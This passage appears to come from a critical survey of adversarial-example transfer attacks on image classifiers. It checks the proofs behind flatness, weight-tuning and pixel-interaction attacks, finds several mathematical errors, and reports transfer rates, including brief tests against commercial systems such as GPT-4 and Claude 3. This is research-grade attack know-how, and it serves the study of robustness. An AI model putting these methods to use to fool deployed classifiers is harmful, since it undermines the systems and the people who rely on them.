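| Block shuffling | 97.0 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 56.4 | 7.7 |
| TPA | 99.7 | 93.5 | 91.0 | 72.8 | 13.4 |

The absolute success rates are probably too high, because Fan and colleagues count every adversarial image that the target misclassifies and don't mention removing images it gets wrong without any perturbation. Against a network adversarially trained with a very large budget, the basic iterated attack scored about 74% from each of four surrogates. A rate that hardly depends on the surrogate probably consists largely of errors the network makes anyway. But such errors raise every row of the table, so they can't explain why TPA beats momentum by 50 points on ViT.

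The experiments don't test whether the curvature argument adds anything to earlier flatness attacks. Fan and colleagues say those attacks penalise the slope only at the example itself, but PGN also evaluates its penalty at random neighbours. PGN is the attack most similar to TPA, and it is not among the baselines.

They also varied λ from 0.1 to 10 with a budget of 8/255, and success rose and then fell as λ increased. With a small λ the attack is almost the ordinary one, and with a large λ it settles in flat regions where the examples no longer fool the surrogate. Widening the neighbourhood from h = 1/255 to about 14/255 raised success fairly steadily, which supports penalising the slope around the example and not just at it.

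In another test, a volunteer rated on a five-point scale how well the outputs of commercial systems matched 100 perturbed images. One of the two lowest ratings went to 79 outputs from Google's image classifier, 56 from GPT-4 and 62 from Claude 3. Fan and colleagues report no such ratings for other attacks, so we can't tell from these results how much the new objective contributed.

### From the gap to gradient alignment

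The objections below come from working through the proof in the paper's appendix, not from a published critique, so each includes enough algebra for a reader to check it. The gradients of L_S and L_T at the adversarial example z are written g_S and g_T.

Fan and colleagues start with a first-order expansion around z, which they treat as exact:

Δ(z) = Δ(x) + δ · (g_T − g_S)

They then square it, using (u + v)² ≤ u² + v². That fails whenever u and v have the same sign. For example, u = v = 1 gives 4 ≤ 2. The mistake is easy to fix, because (u + v)² ≤ (1 + c)u² + (1 + 1/c)v² for any c > 0. Two accurate models have almost the same loss on a clean image, so u = Δ(x) is tiny. Taking c = 10 then raises the important term, v², by only a tenth.

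An inner product is at most the product of the lengths, so

[δ · (g_T − g_S)]² ≤ ‖δ‖² · (‖g_T‖² + ‖g_S‖² − 2 g_S · g_T)

This step is correct. The last term contains the gradient alignment at the adversarial example, and the bound gets smaller as the two gradients align better. The attacker doesn't know g_T, so the rest of the proof is an attempt to replace everything that depends on it.

### Where the curvature comes from

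Let P_S and P_T be the probabilities that the surrogate and the target give the true label at z, so that L_S = −log P_S and L_T = −log P_T. Then g_S · g_T = (1/P_T) · ∇P_T · ∇log P_S. Since 1/P_T is at least 1, Fan and colleagues remove it and write

E[‖δ‖² g_S · g_T] ≥ E[‖δ‖² ∇P_T · ∇log P_S]

Removing a factor of at least 1 makes a positive number smaller but a negative one larger, so the step needs g_S · g_T ≥ 0 at the adversarial examples. None of the five assumptions guarantees this. The appendix's justification is that adversarial examples made on the surrogate are often somewhat effective against the target. But a theorem about transfer is supposed to establish something close to this, that following the surrogate's gradient also raises the target's loss.

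Granting the premise makes the rest of this step unnecessary. If g_S · g_T ≥ 0, then −2 g_S · g_T is at most zero and we can simply drop it:

‖g_T − g_S‖² ≤ ‖g_T‖² + ‖g_S‖²

The resulting bound is at least as tight as the published one and has no curvature term.

Fan and colleagues instead integrate by parts, which moves the derivative from P_T to log P_S:

E[‖δ‖² ∇P_T · ∇log P_S] = −E[‖δ‖² P_T Σ_i ∂²log P_S/∂z_i²]

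The average is an integral weighted by the density p(x), which also has a derivative, so the right-hand side is missing the term −∫ ‖δ‖² P_T ∇p · ∇log P_S dx, as well as further terms if δ differs between images. The missing terms can account for the entire left-hand side. For example, if there is one input dimension and both losses are linear with slope k, the left-hand side is δ²k² times the average of P_T, which is positive, while the right-hand side is zero because a linear function has no curvature.

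They next claim that the second derivatives of log P_S are never positive, reasoning that a ReLU network makes P_S piecewise linear. That reasoning is wrong, because the softmax makes P_S nonlinear. The claim still holds wherever the logits are linear in the input, because log P_S is concave there. At the boundaries between linear regions, the slope jumps and the second derivative doesn't exist.

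They also write P_T ≤ P_S, although their fourth assumption implies P_T ≥ P_S. This slip is harmless because the inequality they need follows from the correct version.

By their own sign claim, then, the curvature enters the bound as

2 · E[‖δ‖² P_S Σ_i ∂²log P_S/∂z_i²] ≤ 0

and can only lower it. In the last lines of the proof they replace each second derivative with its absolute value and P_S with 1. The inequality stays valid, but a term that helped the attacker becomes a penalty. The conclusion that an attack must also control curvature depends on this loose step.

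Even as printed, the term is small at adversarial examples where the surrogate gives the true label a low probability. With two classes and logits that are linear in the region, the squared slope of the surrogate's loss is (1 − P_S)²‖v‖² and its summed curvature is P_S(1 − P_S)‖v‖², where v is the difference between the two logits' gradients. When the surrogate gives the true label a probability of 1%, the curvature is about 1% of the squared slope.

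### The target's slope and the constant C

The proof still has to bound ‖g_T‖², the target's squared slope at the adversarial example. Fan and colleagues write

∫ p(x + δ) · [‖g_T‖² − ‖g_S‖²] dx = ∫ p(x) · [‖∇L_T(x)‖² − ‖∇L_S(x)‖²] dx

This step renames x + δ as x, which is allowed if δ is the same for every image, but an attack computes a separate δ for each one. The proof relies on this step to turn facts about the target on clean images into facts about the target on adversarial ones.

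A single nonzero δ also contradicts the assumption that p(x + δ) ≤ p(x), which the proof applies at every x. Both sides integrate to 1, so the inequality could hold everywhere only if the two sides were equal everywhere. The density would then repeat with every shift by δ, so it could not integrate to 1.

The next inequality has the form ‖u‖² − ‖v‖² ≤ ‖u − v‖², where u and v are the target's and the surrogate's gradients at a clean image. This is false for u = 2 and v = 1, where it gives 3 ≤ 1. It fails whenever the cosine between the gradients exceeds ‖v‖/‖u‖, that is, when the gradients are well aligned and the target's is longer. The correct version is ‖u‖² ≤ 2‖v‖² + 2‖u − v‖², which makes the bound on ‖u‖² twice as large.

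The constant C is a more serious problem. The proof has to convert an average weighted by p(x + δ) into one weighted by p(x), which introduces a factor C, the largest value of p(x)/p(x + δ). Fan and colleagues conclude that C is at most 1 by assuming that the density does not fall along δ. But their third assumption requires the density at x + δ to be no higher than at x, which makes the ratio at least 1.

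C could be enormous. The paper defends the third assumption by pointing out that adversarial examples are specially made and uncommon in nature. If an adversarial image is a million times less likely than its clean image, C is at least a million, and so is the factor in front of the squared slope. If the adversarial image never occurs naturally, C is infinite.

### From the gap to the target's loss

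Fan and colleagues do not derive the final guarantee, L_T(z)² ≥ |L_S(z)² − K|, but say that it follows from basic norm inequalities. It does not. Suppose the surrogate's loss is 10, the target's is 9 and K is 1. The squared gap is 1, as the bound allows, but the guarantee would require 81 ≥ 99. The inequality that does follow from Δ(z)² ≤ K is

L_T(z) ≥ L_S(z) − √K

which gives 9 here. Since K bounds an average over images, the valid statement concerns the average losses too. The printed version even improves as the bound gets worse. With a surrogate loss of 1 and K = 100, it promises a target loss of almost 10.

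Even with this correction, and with every other step taken as printed, the theorem guarantees nothing useful. Fan and colleagues justify the first-order expansion by taking δ to be small, which makes the surrogate's loss nearly linear between x and z. In that case

L_S(z) − L_S(x) = δ · g_S ≤ ‖δ‖ · ‖g_S‖ ≤ √K

where the last inequality holds because the slope term alone contributes at least ‖δ‖²‖g_S‖² to K. So L_S(z) − √K never exceeds L_S(x). The theorem guarantees the attacker a target loss no higher than the surrogate's loss on the clean image, which is close to zero. The same holds for the averages.

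K can be small if the surrogate's loss is not linear between x and z, but then the theorem can be false. Suppose the clean images lie between −1 and 1 on a line, and the attacker adds 3 to each, moving them to between 2 and 4. The surrogate's loss is almost zero up to 1, climbs to 10 at 2 and stays there. The target's loss is almost zero everywhere. All five assumptions hold for the clean images, g_S · g_T is zero and so not negative, and δ is the same for every image. The models agree on clean images, and the surrogate's loss has no slope or curvature at the adversarial examples, so K is zero. The theorem then implies that the target's loss at the adversarial examples is 10, when it is almost zero. Dividing all distances by 1,000 makes δ tiny without changing the result.

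Fan and colleagues argue that the theory still applies to large perturbations because an attack moves in small steps. But adding up the steps would involve the gradients at every point along the path, while the theorem contains only the surrogate's gradient at the end of the path.

The target's loss always equals the surrogate's loss plus a gap, so that step still holds. Looking for high loss and small slopes across a neighbourhood still stands as a heuristic, and the measured gains do not depend on the proof. It is true that flatness alone is not enough, as the one-dimensional example shows, but the reason is that the target's loss may not have the same plateau as the surrogate's.

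### A bound that contains the gap itself

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, from November 2025, handles the difference between the models more directly. In the notation used here, where the attacker raises the loss, its bound is

average of L_T near z ≥ L_S(z) − [βD(z) + (1 − β)G(z)] − M

D and G are the worst-case drop and the gradient-norm measure of sharpness, and β is between 0 and 1. M is the largest difference between the target's and the surrogate's loss anywhere in the neighbourhood. (The printed formula gives each loss two points as arguments without explaining what that means. This is the reading under which the proof works.)

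The proof has two steps. First, the target's loss at any point of the neighbourhood is at least the surrogate's loss there minus M, by the definition of M. Second, the surrogate's loss there is at least L_S(z) − D(z) by the definition of D, and at least L_S(z) − G(z) by the mean value theorem, so it is also at least L_S(z) minus any weighted mean of D(z) and G(z).

The second step has a small flaw. The paper assumes that a random displacement that changes each pixel value by at most ξ has length at most ξ, but for a 299 by 299 colour image its typical Euclidean length is 299ξ. Measuring the gradient by the sum of the absolute values of its components would fix this.

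The bound otherwise needs almost no assumptions about the models, which is why we learn so little from it about transfer. It holds for any two models, however different, because M accounts for the whole difference. If the surrogate's loss is 10 throughout the neighbourhood and the target's is 0.5, then M is 9.5 and the bound correctly guarantees 0.5. The attacker can't compute M, and the proof doesn't show that a flatter example makes it smaller.

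Flatness appears in the bound only because the left-hand side is an average over a neighbourhood. For the adversarial example itself, the same reasoning gives L_T(z) ≥ L_S(z) − M, with no flatness term. So the theorem doesn't show that flatness makes the example transfer.

To get from losses to success rates, the paper also assumes that an attack tends to succeed more often on models with a higher loss on the adversarial examples. The evidence is a plot for two attacks on Inception-v3 and seven target models, where ranking the models by loss and by success rate gave the same order. The proof of the bound does not use this assumption.

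The paper's ablation is better evidence of what drives its attack. From Inception-v3 to ResNet50, momentum with 20 random neighbours per step reached 79.9%. Adding the flatness objective, along with three extra gradients per neighbour, raised this to 87.2%, and a better way of choosing neighbours raised it to 90.1%. The extra gradients probably account for most of the first gain, since the flatness term hardly changes their weights.

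The paper also reports that transfer was best at an intermediate β, better than with D or G alone. The bound can't explain this, since it is tightest with D alone.

### Targets as surrogates with altered weights

Chen, Feng and colleagues make an explicit assumption about the target in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2024), published at the AAAI conference in 2025. They assume that every target has the surrogate's architecture and differs only in its weights. If θ denotes the surrogate's weights and η a random change to them, the attacker should solve

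maximise E_η[L(x + δ; θ + η)] over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This ties flatness in the input to flatness in the weights. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* also makes this link, defining flat maxima as regions where small changes in the model's parameters barely change the loss.

To justify a search for flat regions in the input, Chen and colleagues try to turn changes in weights into changes in the image. Their first proposition states that for any small enough η there is an input perturbation s such that the surrogate's output at x + s is close to the altered model's output at x. The proof assumes that the output f depends continuously on the weights and that it changes at a limited rate as the input changes:

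1. A small η changes the output at x by at most some small amount e.
2. A short enough s also changes the output by at most e.
3. So f(x + s; θ) and f(x; θ + η) differ by at most 2e.

The argument also works with s = 0, and the bound on the difference then improves to e. The proposition is true because small changes have small effects, and it does not show that an input perturbation can imitate a change of weights. A useful version would have to give the length of s needed to reproduce a weight change of a given size, and hold for weight changes as large as the differences between separately trained networks.

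Chen and colleagues next replace the average over weight changes with an average over input perturbations, and then with the worst case over those perturbations. The result is RAP's objective, and a first-order approximation of it is roughly PGN's objective.

Their second proposition claims that the norms of the input gradient and the weight gradient are positively correlated. The proof divides one side of an approximate equality by the length of η and the other by the length of s, and keeps the equality, which is valid only if the lengths are equal. They also measured a correlation of 0.93 across images. The simple explanation for this strong correlation is that both gradients contain the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits, which is near zero for every image that the network classifies confidently and correctly.

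Their attack changes the surrogate as it goes. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the surrogate's loss on the clean image plus its loss on the current adversarial example.
2. Move the weights a little in the direction that raises this sum, and compute the gradient of the sum with respect to the weights there.
3. Take a small step from the original weights that lowers the sum.
4. Update δ with a PGN-style step, averaging gradients over 20 random neighbours.

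When the image is finished, the attacker restores the original weights. The first three steps amount to adversarial training on a single image with sharpness-aware minimisation. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang, Hu and colleagues, adversarial examples made on surrogates trained with either method had already transferred better than those made on ordinary surrogates, so the attack may work for the same reasons, whatever they are.

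Chen and colleagues report a transfer rate of 59.0% from ResNet50 to the vision transformer ViT-B/16, compared with 49.2% for PGN, 11.7% for momentum and 10.8% for RAP. Fan and colleagues report 43.1% for momentum and 62.6% for RAP on a ViT, so the two papers' absolute numbers are not comparable. The size of the gain depends on the surrogate. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the attack reached 39.2% on ViT-B/16 and conditional sampling reached 38.2%, while conditional sampling was slightly ahead on ResNet101.

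These targets have different architectures from the surrogate, so the theory does not cover them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's premise may not hold in practice. They provide a way to test it by adding random noise to the surrogate's weights and measuring how much its output on an adversarial example changes. If real targets behave like the surrogate with noisy weights, examples whose output changes less should transfer better.

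Among 100 adversarial examples made on ResNet50, this score had a correlation of −0.64 with the effect on VGG16, in the predicted direction. It was much worse at ranking attacks. PGN fooled DenseNet121 on 82.5% of the images and momentum on 39.1%, but at the middle of three noise levels PGN scored 1.98 and momentum 1.75, which would make momentum the better attack. Chen and colleagues attribute this to using only ten noise samples. Random noise in the weights may also be a poor model of how one trained network differs from another.

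## Interactions between perturbed pixels

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) examines how much the pixels of a perturbation depend on one another, whereas the flatness arguments treat the perturbation as one displacement of the whole image. The paper hypothesizes that perturbations transfer badly when their pixels cooperate strongly on the surrogate, and that several successful attacks work by weakening this cooperation. The definitions come from game theory, but they measure something closely related to the curvature of the surrogate's loss.

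### Sharing the credit among pixels

Let v(S) be the attack score when the attacker changes only the pixels in a set S. The score is the highest logit of any wrong label minus the true label's logit, so a positive score means the surrogate misclassifies the image. The score of the clean image is v(∅), and the score with all n pixels changed is v(Ω).

The Shapley value is a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are pixels, and the winnings are the rise in score, v(Ω) − v(∅). Pixel i's Shapley value is the average rise in score when pixel i is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the pixels one at a time.

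The interaction of pixels i and j, written I_ij, is the amount by which pixel i's Shapley value is higher when pixel j is always perturbed than when it never is. Written out, it is an average of

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

over sets S of the other pixels. Every size of S has the same weight in this average, and so does every set of a given size.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the attack score is −3 with neither perturbed, −2 with either one perturbed and 1 with both. Then S can only be empty, and the interaction is 1 − (−2) − (−2) + (−3) = 2. Each pixel adds 1 on its own, but together they add 4, a surplus of 2. If each pixel had the same separate effect on a target model but the surplus were missing, the score would be −1 and the target would still classify the image correctly.

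Computing one interaction exactly takes a number of network evaluations that grows exponentially with n. The average over all pairs is much cheaper, because

average I_ij = 1/(n − 1) · average over i of [v(Ω) − v(Ω∖{i}) − v({i}) + v(∅)]

The bracket is what pixel i adds when it joins last minus what it adds when it joins first. A 224 by 224 colour image would still need about 300,000 evaluations, so Wang, Ren and colleagues divide the image into a 16 by 16 grid and treat each cell as one unit, which reduces the number of evaluations to 514.

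### From interactions to curvature

Let g be the gradient of the score at the clean image and H the matrix of its second derivatives. To second order,

v(S) ≈ v(∅) + Σ_{i in S} g_i δ_i + ½ Σ_{i, j in S} H_ij δ_i δ_j

When we put this into the four-term difference, the constant and the linear terms cancel, and so does every product that doesn't involve both i and j. What remains is I_ij ≈ H_ij δ_i δ_j, whatever the set S. Pixel i's total interaction with the rest of the image is therefore

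Σ_{j≠i} H_ij δ_i δ_j

Summing this over i gives δᵀHδ without the terms H_ii δ_i². Since δᵀHδ is the second derivative of the score as the image moves along δ, penalizing interactions penalizes curvature along the perturbation. This curvature is measured in a single direction from the clean image, whereas the flatness measures D, G and A cover many directions around the adversarial example.

The approximation predicts no interactions for the ReLU networks in these experiments, because their logits are piecewise linear in the input and the second derivatives of the score are therefore zero wherever they exist. Yet the average interactions measured for an ordinary attack were between 0.4 and 0.9 on four networks. These interactions must come from points where the slope changes abruptly, which an expansion at the clean image can't detect.

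We can avoid the problem by starting from the formula for the average. If each pixel changes only a little, v(Ω) − v(Ω∖{i}) is about δ_i times the i-th partial derivative at x + δ, and v({i}) − v(∅) is about δ_i times the same derivative at x. Adding up over the pixels,

sum of all interactions ≈ δ · [∇v(x + δ) − ∇v(x)]

So the total interaction is how much more steeply the score rises along δ at the adversarial example than at the clean image.

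### What the propositions prove

Wang, Ren and colleagues prove three propositions about the average interaction on the surrogate:

- An attack with many steps produces larger interactions than a single step of the same total length.
- Averaging each gradient over Gaussian noise, as the variance-reduced attack does, makes the interactions of a many-step attack smaller.
- Momentum also makes them smaller.

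The propositions concern plain gradient steps, with no signs, clipping or normalisation. They compare averages over pairs of pixels, and the noise result also averages over images. The paper rewrites the momentum rule so that the running vector is the mean of all the gradients so far, because the original rule produces perturbations of a different size. It leaves open a proof for other forms of momentum.

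The proofs for the number of steps and for momentum rest on the same calculation. Near the clean image, the gradient at x + δ is about g + Hδ, so every step after the first follows a slightly different direction. After m steps of size α, ignoring higher powers of H, the perturbations are

one step: αm · g

many steps: αm · g + ½α²m(m − 1) · Hg

rewritten momentum: αm · g + ¼α²m(m − 1) · Hg

The extra term raises δᵀHδ by about α³m²(m − 1)‖Hg‖² for the many-step attack and by half as much for the momentum attack, and neither amount can be negative. In this approximation, the momentum perturbation lies exactly halfway between the other two.

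The paper justifies dropping the higher powers by measuring the entries of H, which are tiny. But a large matrix with tiny entries can still have a large effect. If every entry of a 150,528 by 150,528 matrix were 0.001, its largest eigenvalue would be about 151.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), largely the same group, repair this step in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*. They keep the quadratic approximation but solve it exactly for infinitely many tiny steps. Suppose g is split into components along the eigenvectors of H, and β = αm is the total step length. A single step multiplies every component by β, while tiny steps multiply a component with eigenvalue h by (exp(βh) − 1)/h, which is 6.4β when βh = 3 and 0.32β when βh = −3. The many-step attack therefore favours directions in which the loss curves upwards, and its total interaction,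 now counting each pixel's interaction with itself, is at least that of the single step.

### Twelve methods and a linear classifier

Zhang, Wang and colleagues extend the claim to twelve ways of improving transfer. Besides noise averaging and momentum, these include RAP, the intermediate-level and feature-importance-aware attacks, and the use of adversarially trained surrogates. Their arguments cover only two-class problems for linear backpropagation, which ignores activation functions in the backward pass, and for a patch-wise attack that spreads excess perturbation to neighbouring pixels. Other arguments are analogies, such as the argument that an attack on small retrained networks is very likely to have smaller interactions because small networks are more nearly linear.

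The proofs assume cross-entropy loss, a quadratic approximation, no sign steps or clipping, and a perturbation that doesn't significantly change which ReLUs are active. If the active ReLUs stay the same, the logits are linear in the input, so the surrogate is in effect a linear classifier. All the curvature then comes from the softmax, and we can write it down. If δ changes the logit of class k by a_k, and the clean image gives that class probability p_k,

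δᵀHδ = Σ_k p_k a_k² − (Σ_k p_k a_k)²

which is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the predicted probabilities. Suppose the true class has probability 0.9 and its only rival 0.1, and that δ lowers the true logit by 2 and raises the rival's by 3. The total interaction is 2.25. With probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 it is only 0.025. On a confidently classified image, then, the proofs compare quantities that are close to zero, while a real attack usually changes the image enough to switch many ReLUs.

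The same paper also tries to prove that low interactions go with high transfer. One of its theorems is that interactions are smaller when the surrogate's predictions for the wrong classes are more balanced. The rest of the argument needs assumptions about the target, without which the paper calls the mathematical analysis of transferability "an ill-defined problem". The paper assumes that networks share some visual concepts for each class but often differ in which wrong class they rank second. If the surrogate ranks dog second for an image of a cat, the attack pushes the image towards dog, which does little on a target that ranks horse second. When the predictions are balanced, the attack mostly weakens "cat", which should work on both networks.

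This is a plausible account of untargeted attacks, but the paper illustrates the step from balanced predictions to transfer and does not prove it. According to the paper, exactly uniform predictions should transfer poorly.

### Low interactions do not imply transfer

Perturbations with smaller interactions do not always transfer better. Halving every entry of a perturbation cuts its interactions to about a quarter, because they are quadratic in δ, but the halved perturbation would normally transfer worse. Wang, Ren and colleagues found that Gaussian noise had smaller interactions than a many-step attack of the same size, but noise is a poor attack on any network. Interactions can at best indicate which perturbations transfer better among those that are equally large and already effective on the surrogate.

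Later papers nevertheless treat the correlation as if it always held. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) proves that its method produces smaller interactions than the momentum attack and presents this as theoretical proof of better black-box transfer. *Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack* (2024) draws the same conclusion about attacks on models that combine images and text. Both infer better transfer to the target model from a calculation on the surrogate and a correlation found in other experiments on other attacks.

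The alignment test gives the missing condition. In the quadratic approximation, and including each pixel's interaction with itself, the gradient of the total interaction is 2Hδ. An attacker who subtracts the total interaction with weight λ follows

g + (1 − 2λ) · Hδ

instead of G = g + Hδ. At λ = ½ only the clean-image gradient g is left, and the attack becomes the one-step attack. Starting from λ = 0, the penalty improves the alignment with the target's gradient t, taken at the same point, exactly when

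cos(Hδ, t) < cos(G, t) · cos(Hδ, G)

So Hδ, the part of the surrogate's gradient that appears as the image moves, has to agree less with the target than its share of G would suggest. This could well be true if the two networks' slopes are more similar than their curvatures. But it depends on both networks, so we can't establish it from H and g alone.

### The correlation

To test the hypothesis, Wang, Ren and colleagues generated perturbations for ImageNet images on ResNet-34, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201. They tested the perturbations from each ResNet on the DenseNets and those from each DenseNet on the ResNets. They varied the form and weight of a penalty on the perturbation's size, and stopped every attack when the perturbation reached the same Euclidean length. For each setting, they averaged the interaction on the surrogate and the rise in the attack score on the target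 over all images. The two averages were negatively correlated across settings.

Each data point is an attack setting rather than an image, so the result doesn't show that images with lower interactions transfer better within a single attack. The experiment also didn't hold the surrogate's loss constant, and the loss probably changed with the settings.

The table uses their other measurements for a second check. It gives the average interaction and, after the slash, the average transfer rate (%) to six or seven other networks, calculated from their published 2020 results. The skip-gradient attack gives more weight to the gradient that flows through a network's skip connections.

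| Surrogate | Plain attack | Skip-gradient | Noise averaging | Interaction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.422 / 43.7 | −0.012 / 74.1 | 0.097 / 70.2 | – / 68.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.926 / 39.3 | 0.037 / 72.3 | 0.270 / 72.5 | – / 61.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.909 / 52.8 | 0.395 / 77.2 | 0.242 / 82.6 | – / 74.0 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.784 / 51.3 | 0.308 / 79.3 | 0.137 / 80.1 | – / 69.0 |

The plain attack has the largest interactions and the lowest transfer rate on every surrogate. Between skip-gradient and noise averaging, the attack with smaller interactions has the higher average transfer rate on three of the four surrogates, and the fourth is almost a tie. This pattern holds for 18 of 26 individual pairs of surrogate and target. These results support the correlation between smaller interactions and better transfer, but only for attacks on the same surrogate. The plain attack on DenseNet-121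 has more than twice the interactions of the plain attack on ResNet-34, yet it transfers better.

### What the penalty adds

The correlation can't show whether lowering interactions causes better transfer. The penalty experiment comes closer, because it changes the attack objective directly:

maximise L_S(x + δ) − λ · (average interaction) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacks ran for 100 steps with a budget of 16/255, and λ was 1 for ResNets and 2 for other surrogates. The transfer rate rose from 37.6% to 63.0% for attacks from DenseNet-201 to Inception-v4, and from 29.4% to 56.4% for attacks from ResNet-34 to Inception-v3. On an Inception-v3 trained on adversarial examples from several models, the rate from ResNet-34 rose from 9.8% to 29.8%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random starts or grid samples, and the gains were far larger than the variation between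 runs. Transfer kept rising as λ increased over the range tested.

For the ordinary targets, the experimenters measured these rates by evaluating each image at the step where the other images transferred best to that target. A real attacker couldn't do this, although every attack in the comparison had the same advantage. The penalty can also reduce success on the surrogate. In an ensemble attack on three networks including ResNet-152, success on ResNet-152 fell from 99.9% to 94.1%.

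The penalty does more than lower interactions, and we can see this from how the attack computes it. Each step draws 32 random groups of 32 cells. For each group B it penalises

v(Ω) − v(Ω∖B) − v(B) + v(∅)

Since the attacker subtracts this, the objective increases with both v(Ω∖B) and v(B), the scores of two partial perturbations, one with an eighth of the cells missing and one with only that eighth present. If the classification loss were the same function as the attack score, then at λ = 1 the full-perturbation terms would cancel, and the attack would maximise only the scores of partial perturbations. That is close to an input-transformation attack that averages over 64 altered copies of the image at each step. The attack takes about 65 gradients per step, compared with one for the plain attack.

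This reading also explains why perturbations that minimised the interactions without the classification loss still transferred moderately well, which Wang, Ren and colleagues found notable. They suggest that such perturbations damage the patterns the network has learned. But minimising v(Ω) − v(Ω∖B) − v(B) includes raising v(Ω∖B) and v(B), the scores of two partial perturbations, so it is an attack even without the classification loss.

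Noise averaging transferred better than the interaction penalty in 24 of 26 pairs. This also suggests that interactions may not be the main cause of poor transfer, since we might otherwise expect the attack that penalises them directly to do best. The gains from the penalty and the skip-gradient attack overlap. On ResNet-34, adding the penalty to the skip-gradient attack raised its average from 74.1% to 78.6%, while adding it to the plain attack raised the average by 25 points. The overlap fits a common mechanism, but that mechanism could be averaging over altered copies as easily as lower interactions. A cleaner experiment would compare the penalty with an attack that only averages the loss over the same partial perturbations.

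### Later tests

The interaction penalty's advantage disappears in the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues. With ten steps, momentum and a ResNet50 surrogate, its attack success rates were 59.4% on VGG16, 36.2% on Inception-v3, 14.8% on ViT and 28.1% on Swin, all within 1.5 percentage points of those for momentum alone. Momentum may already provide most of the penalty's benefit, or the penalty may need many more steps. Either way, an attacker using the standard ten steps gains almost nothing from the extra computation.

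Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*, compared individual images instead of attack settings. They attacked ResNet-18 and the transformer Swin-T using 50 ImageNet images, split the adversarial images at the median interaction, and measured how often each half fooled other networks. They did this separately for different orders of interaction, where the order is the number of other image patches present when two patches interact. For high orders, the images with larger interactions transferred better from ResNet-18 and worse from Swin-T.

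This is not a direct replication, because Sumiyasu and colleagues removed patches of the image instead of the perturbation and scored the true class. A large interaction in their sense therefore corresponds roughly to a small one in the attack score. After accounting for this reversal, the ResNet-18 result agrees with the hypothesis and the Swin-T result contradicts it. Each half has only about 25 images, so a single image changes the success rate by about 4 percentage points. Still, the contradictory result on a transformer is a reason for caution, because the original correlation experiment covered only ResNets and DenseNets, two families of convolutional networks with skip connections.

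## Why every transfer theorem needs a premise about the target

No theorem can guarantee that a perturbation δ fools the target if δ scores well on some function of the surrogate, unless the theorem also assumes something about the target. The proof is short and covers every attack objective, every optimiser and any number of surrogates.

### A target that no small perturbation fools

Suppose any two clean images from different classes are more than 2ε apart in the max-norm. Define a target that assigns each point to the class of its nearest clean image in the same norm.

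1. Take a clean image x of class y and any δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Since x is itself a clean image of class y, d_y(x + δ) ≤ ε.
2. Every clean image of another class is more than 2ε from x. It is therefore more than ε from x + δ, so d_k(x + δ) > ε for every k ≠ y.
3. The target therefore assigns x + δ to class y.

With δ = 0, the same steps show that the target classifies every clean image correctly. The steps don't depend on how the attacker chose δ, so the transfer rate to this target is 0% whether the attacker maximises the logit loss, searches for a flat region or averages over a hundred surrogates.

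*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) builds essentially this classifier to show that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. Its theorem requires classes at least 2ε apart. The argument here requires slightly more, because at exactly 2ε a point halfway between two classes is a tie.

The argument also works for the loss. Give the target the logits −c · d_k(z) for some positive c, and let s be the smallest distance between two classes. Steps 1 and 2 show that the true logit leads every other by at least c(s − 2ε), so with K classes

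L_T(x + δ) ≤ log(1 + (K − 1) · exp(−c(s − 2ε)))

The right-hand side goes to zero as c grows, so any lower bound on the target's loss that contains only surrogate quantities must be zero or less.

An upper bound on transfer also needs a premise about the target. A target could classify every clean image correctly and every other point incorrectly, so every nonzero δ would fool it. Knowing only the surrogate therefore does not rule out any transfer rate from 0% to 100%.

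### How far apart real images are

On each of four image datasets, Yang and colleagues measured the smallest max-norm distance between two training images of different classes, and between a test image and a training image of another class. The last column follows from the smaller of the two distances.

| Dataset | Training to training | Test to training | The argument covers budgets below |
|---|---|---|---|
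| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.812 | 94/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 27/255 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 12/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 23/255 |

The usual budget of 16/255 is small enough for CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, but not for SVHN. On CIFAR-10, setting c = 80 keeps the constructed target's loss below 0.01 at every point the attacker can reach from a training image within that budget.

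Yang and colleagues removed three of SVHN's 73,257 training images because of a duplicate with two labels and a very noisy picture, and they removed a similarly small number from Restricted ImageNet. Restricted ImageNet contains only some of the ImageNet classes, so the distance measured on it may not hold for all 1,000. The distances also describe finite sets of images, not everything that a camera could record.

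Photographs are far apart in the max-norm because a large difference in one pixel is enough. Even two pictures of cats are usually far apart. Separation therefore makes a robust classifier possible, but it doesn't make the classifier easy to learn.

The constructed target is hard to learn because it needs every clean image, including the test images. If it had only the training images, step 1 would fail for most test images, because their nearest training image is usually much more than ε away. Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training and two related methods left large gaps between training and test accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies generalisation as the difficulty in learning robust classifiers, and stresses the amount of training data.

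So an attacker is unlikely to meet this target in practice, but a theorem about transfer still has to exclude it with a stated premise. The obvious candidate is that the target is accurate on clean images and that some perturbation within the budget fools it.

### Accurate, vulnerable and still not fooled

That premise is too weak. Put the clean images on a line, with class A at 0 and class B at −1 and 1, and let ε = 0.2. One model assigns A to the points between −0.9 and 0.1, and another to the points between −0.1 and 0.9. Both models are right on every clean image. At 0 their loss gradients point in opposite directions. A step of +0.2 fools only the first model and a step of −0.2 only the second, and no single step fools both. (For opposite gradients, the lemma in *TRS* gives the same answer: no δ has a positive component along both.)

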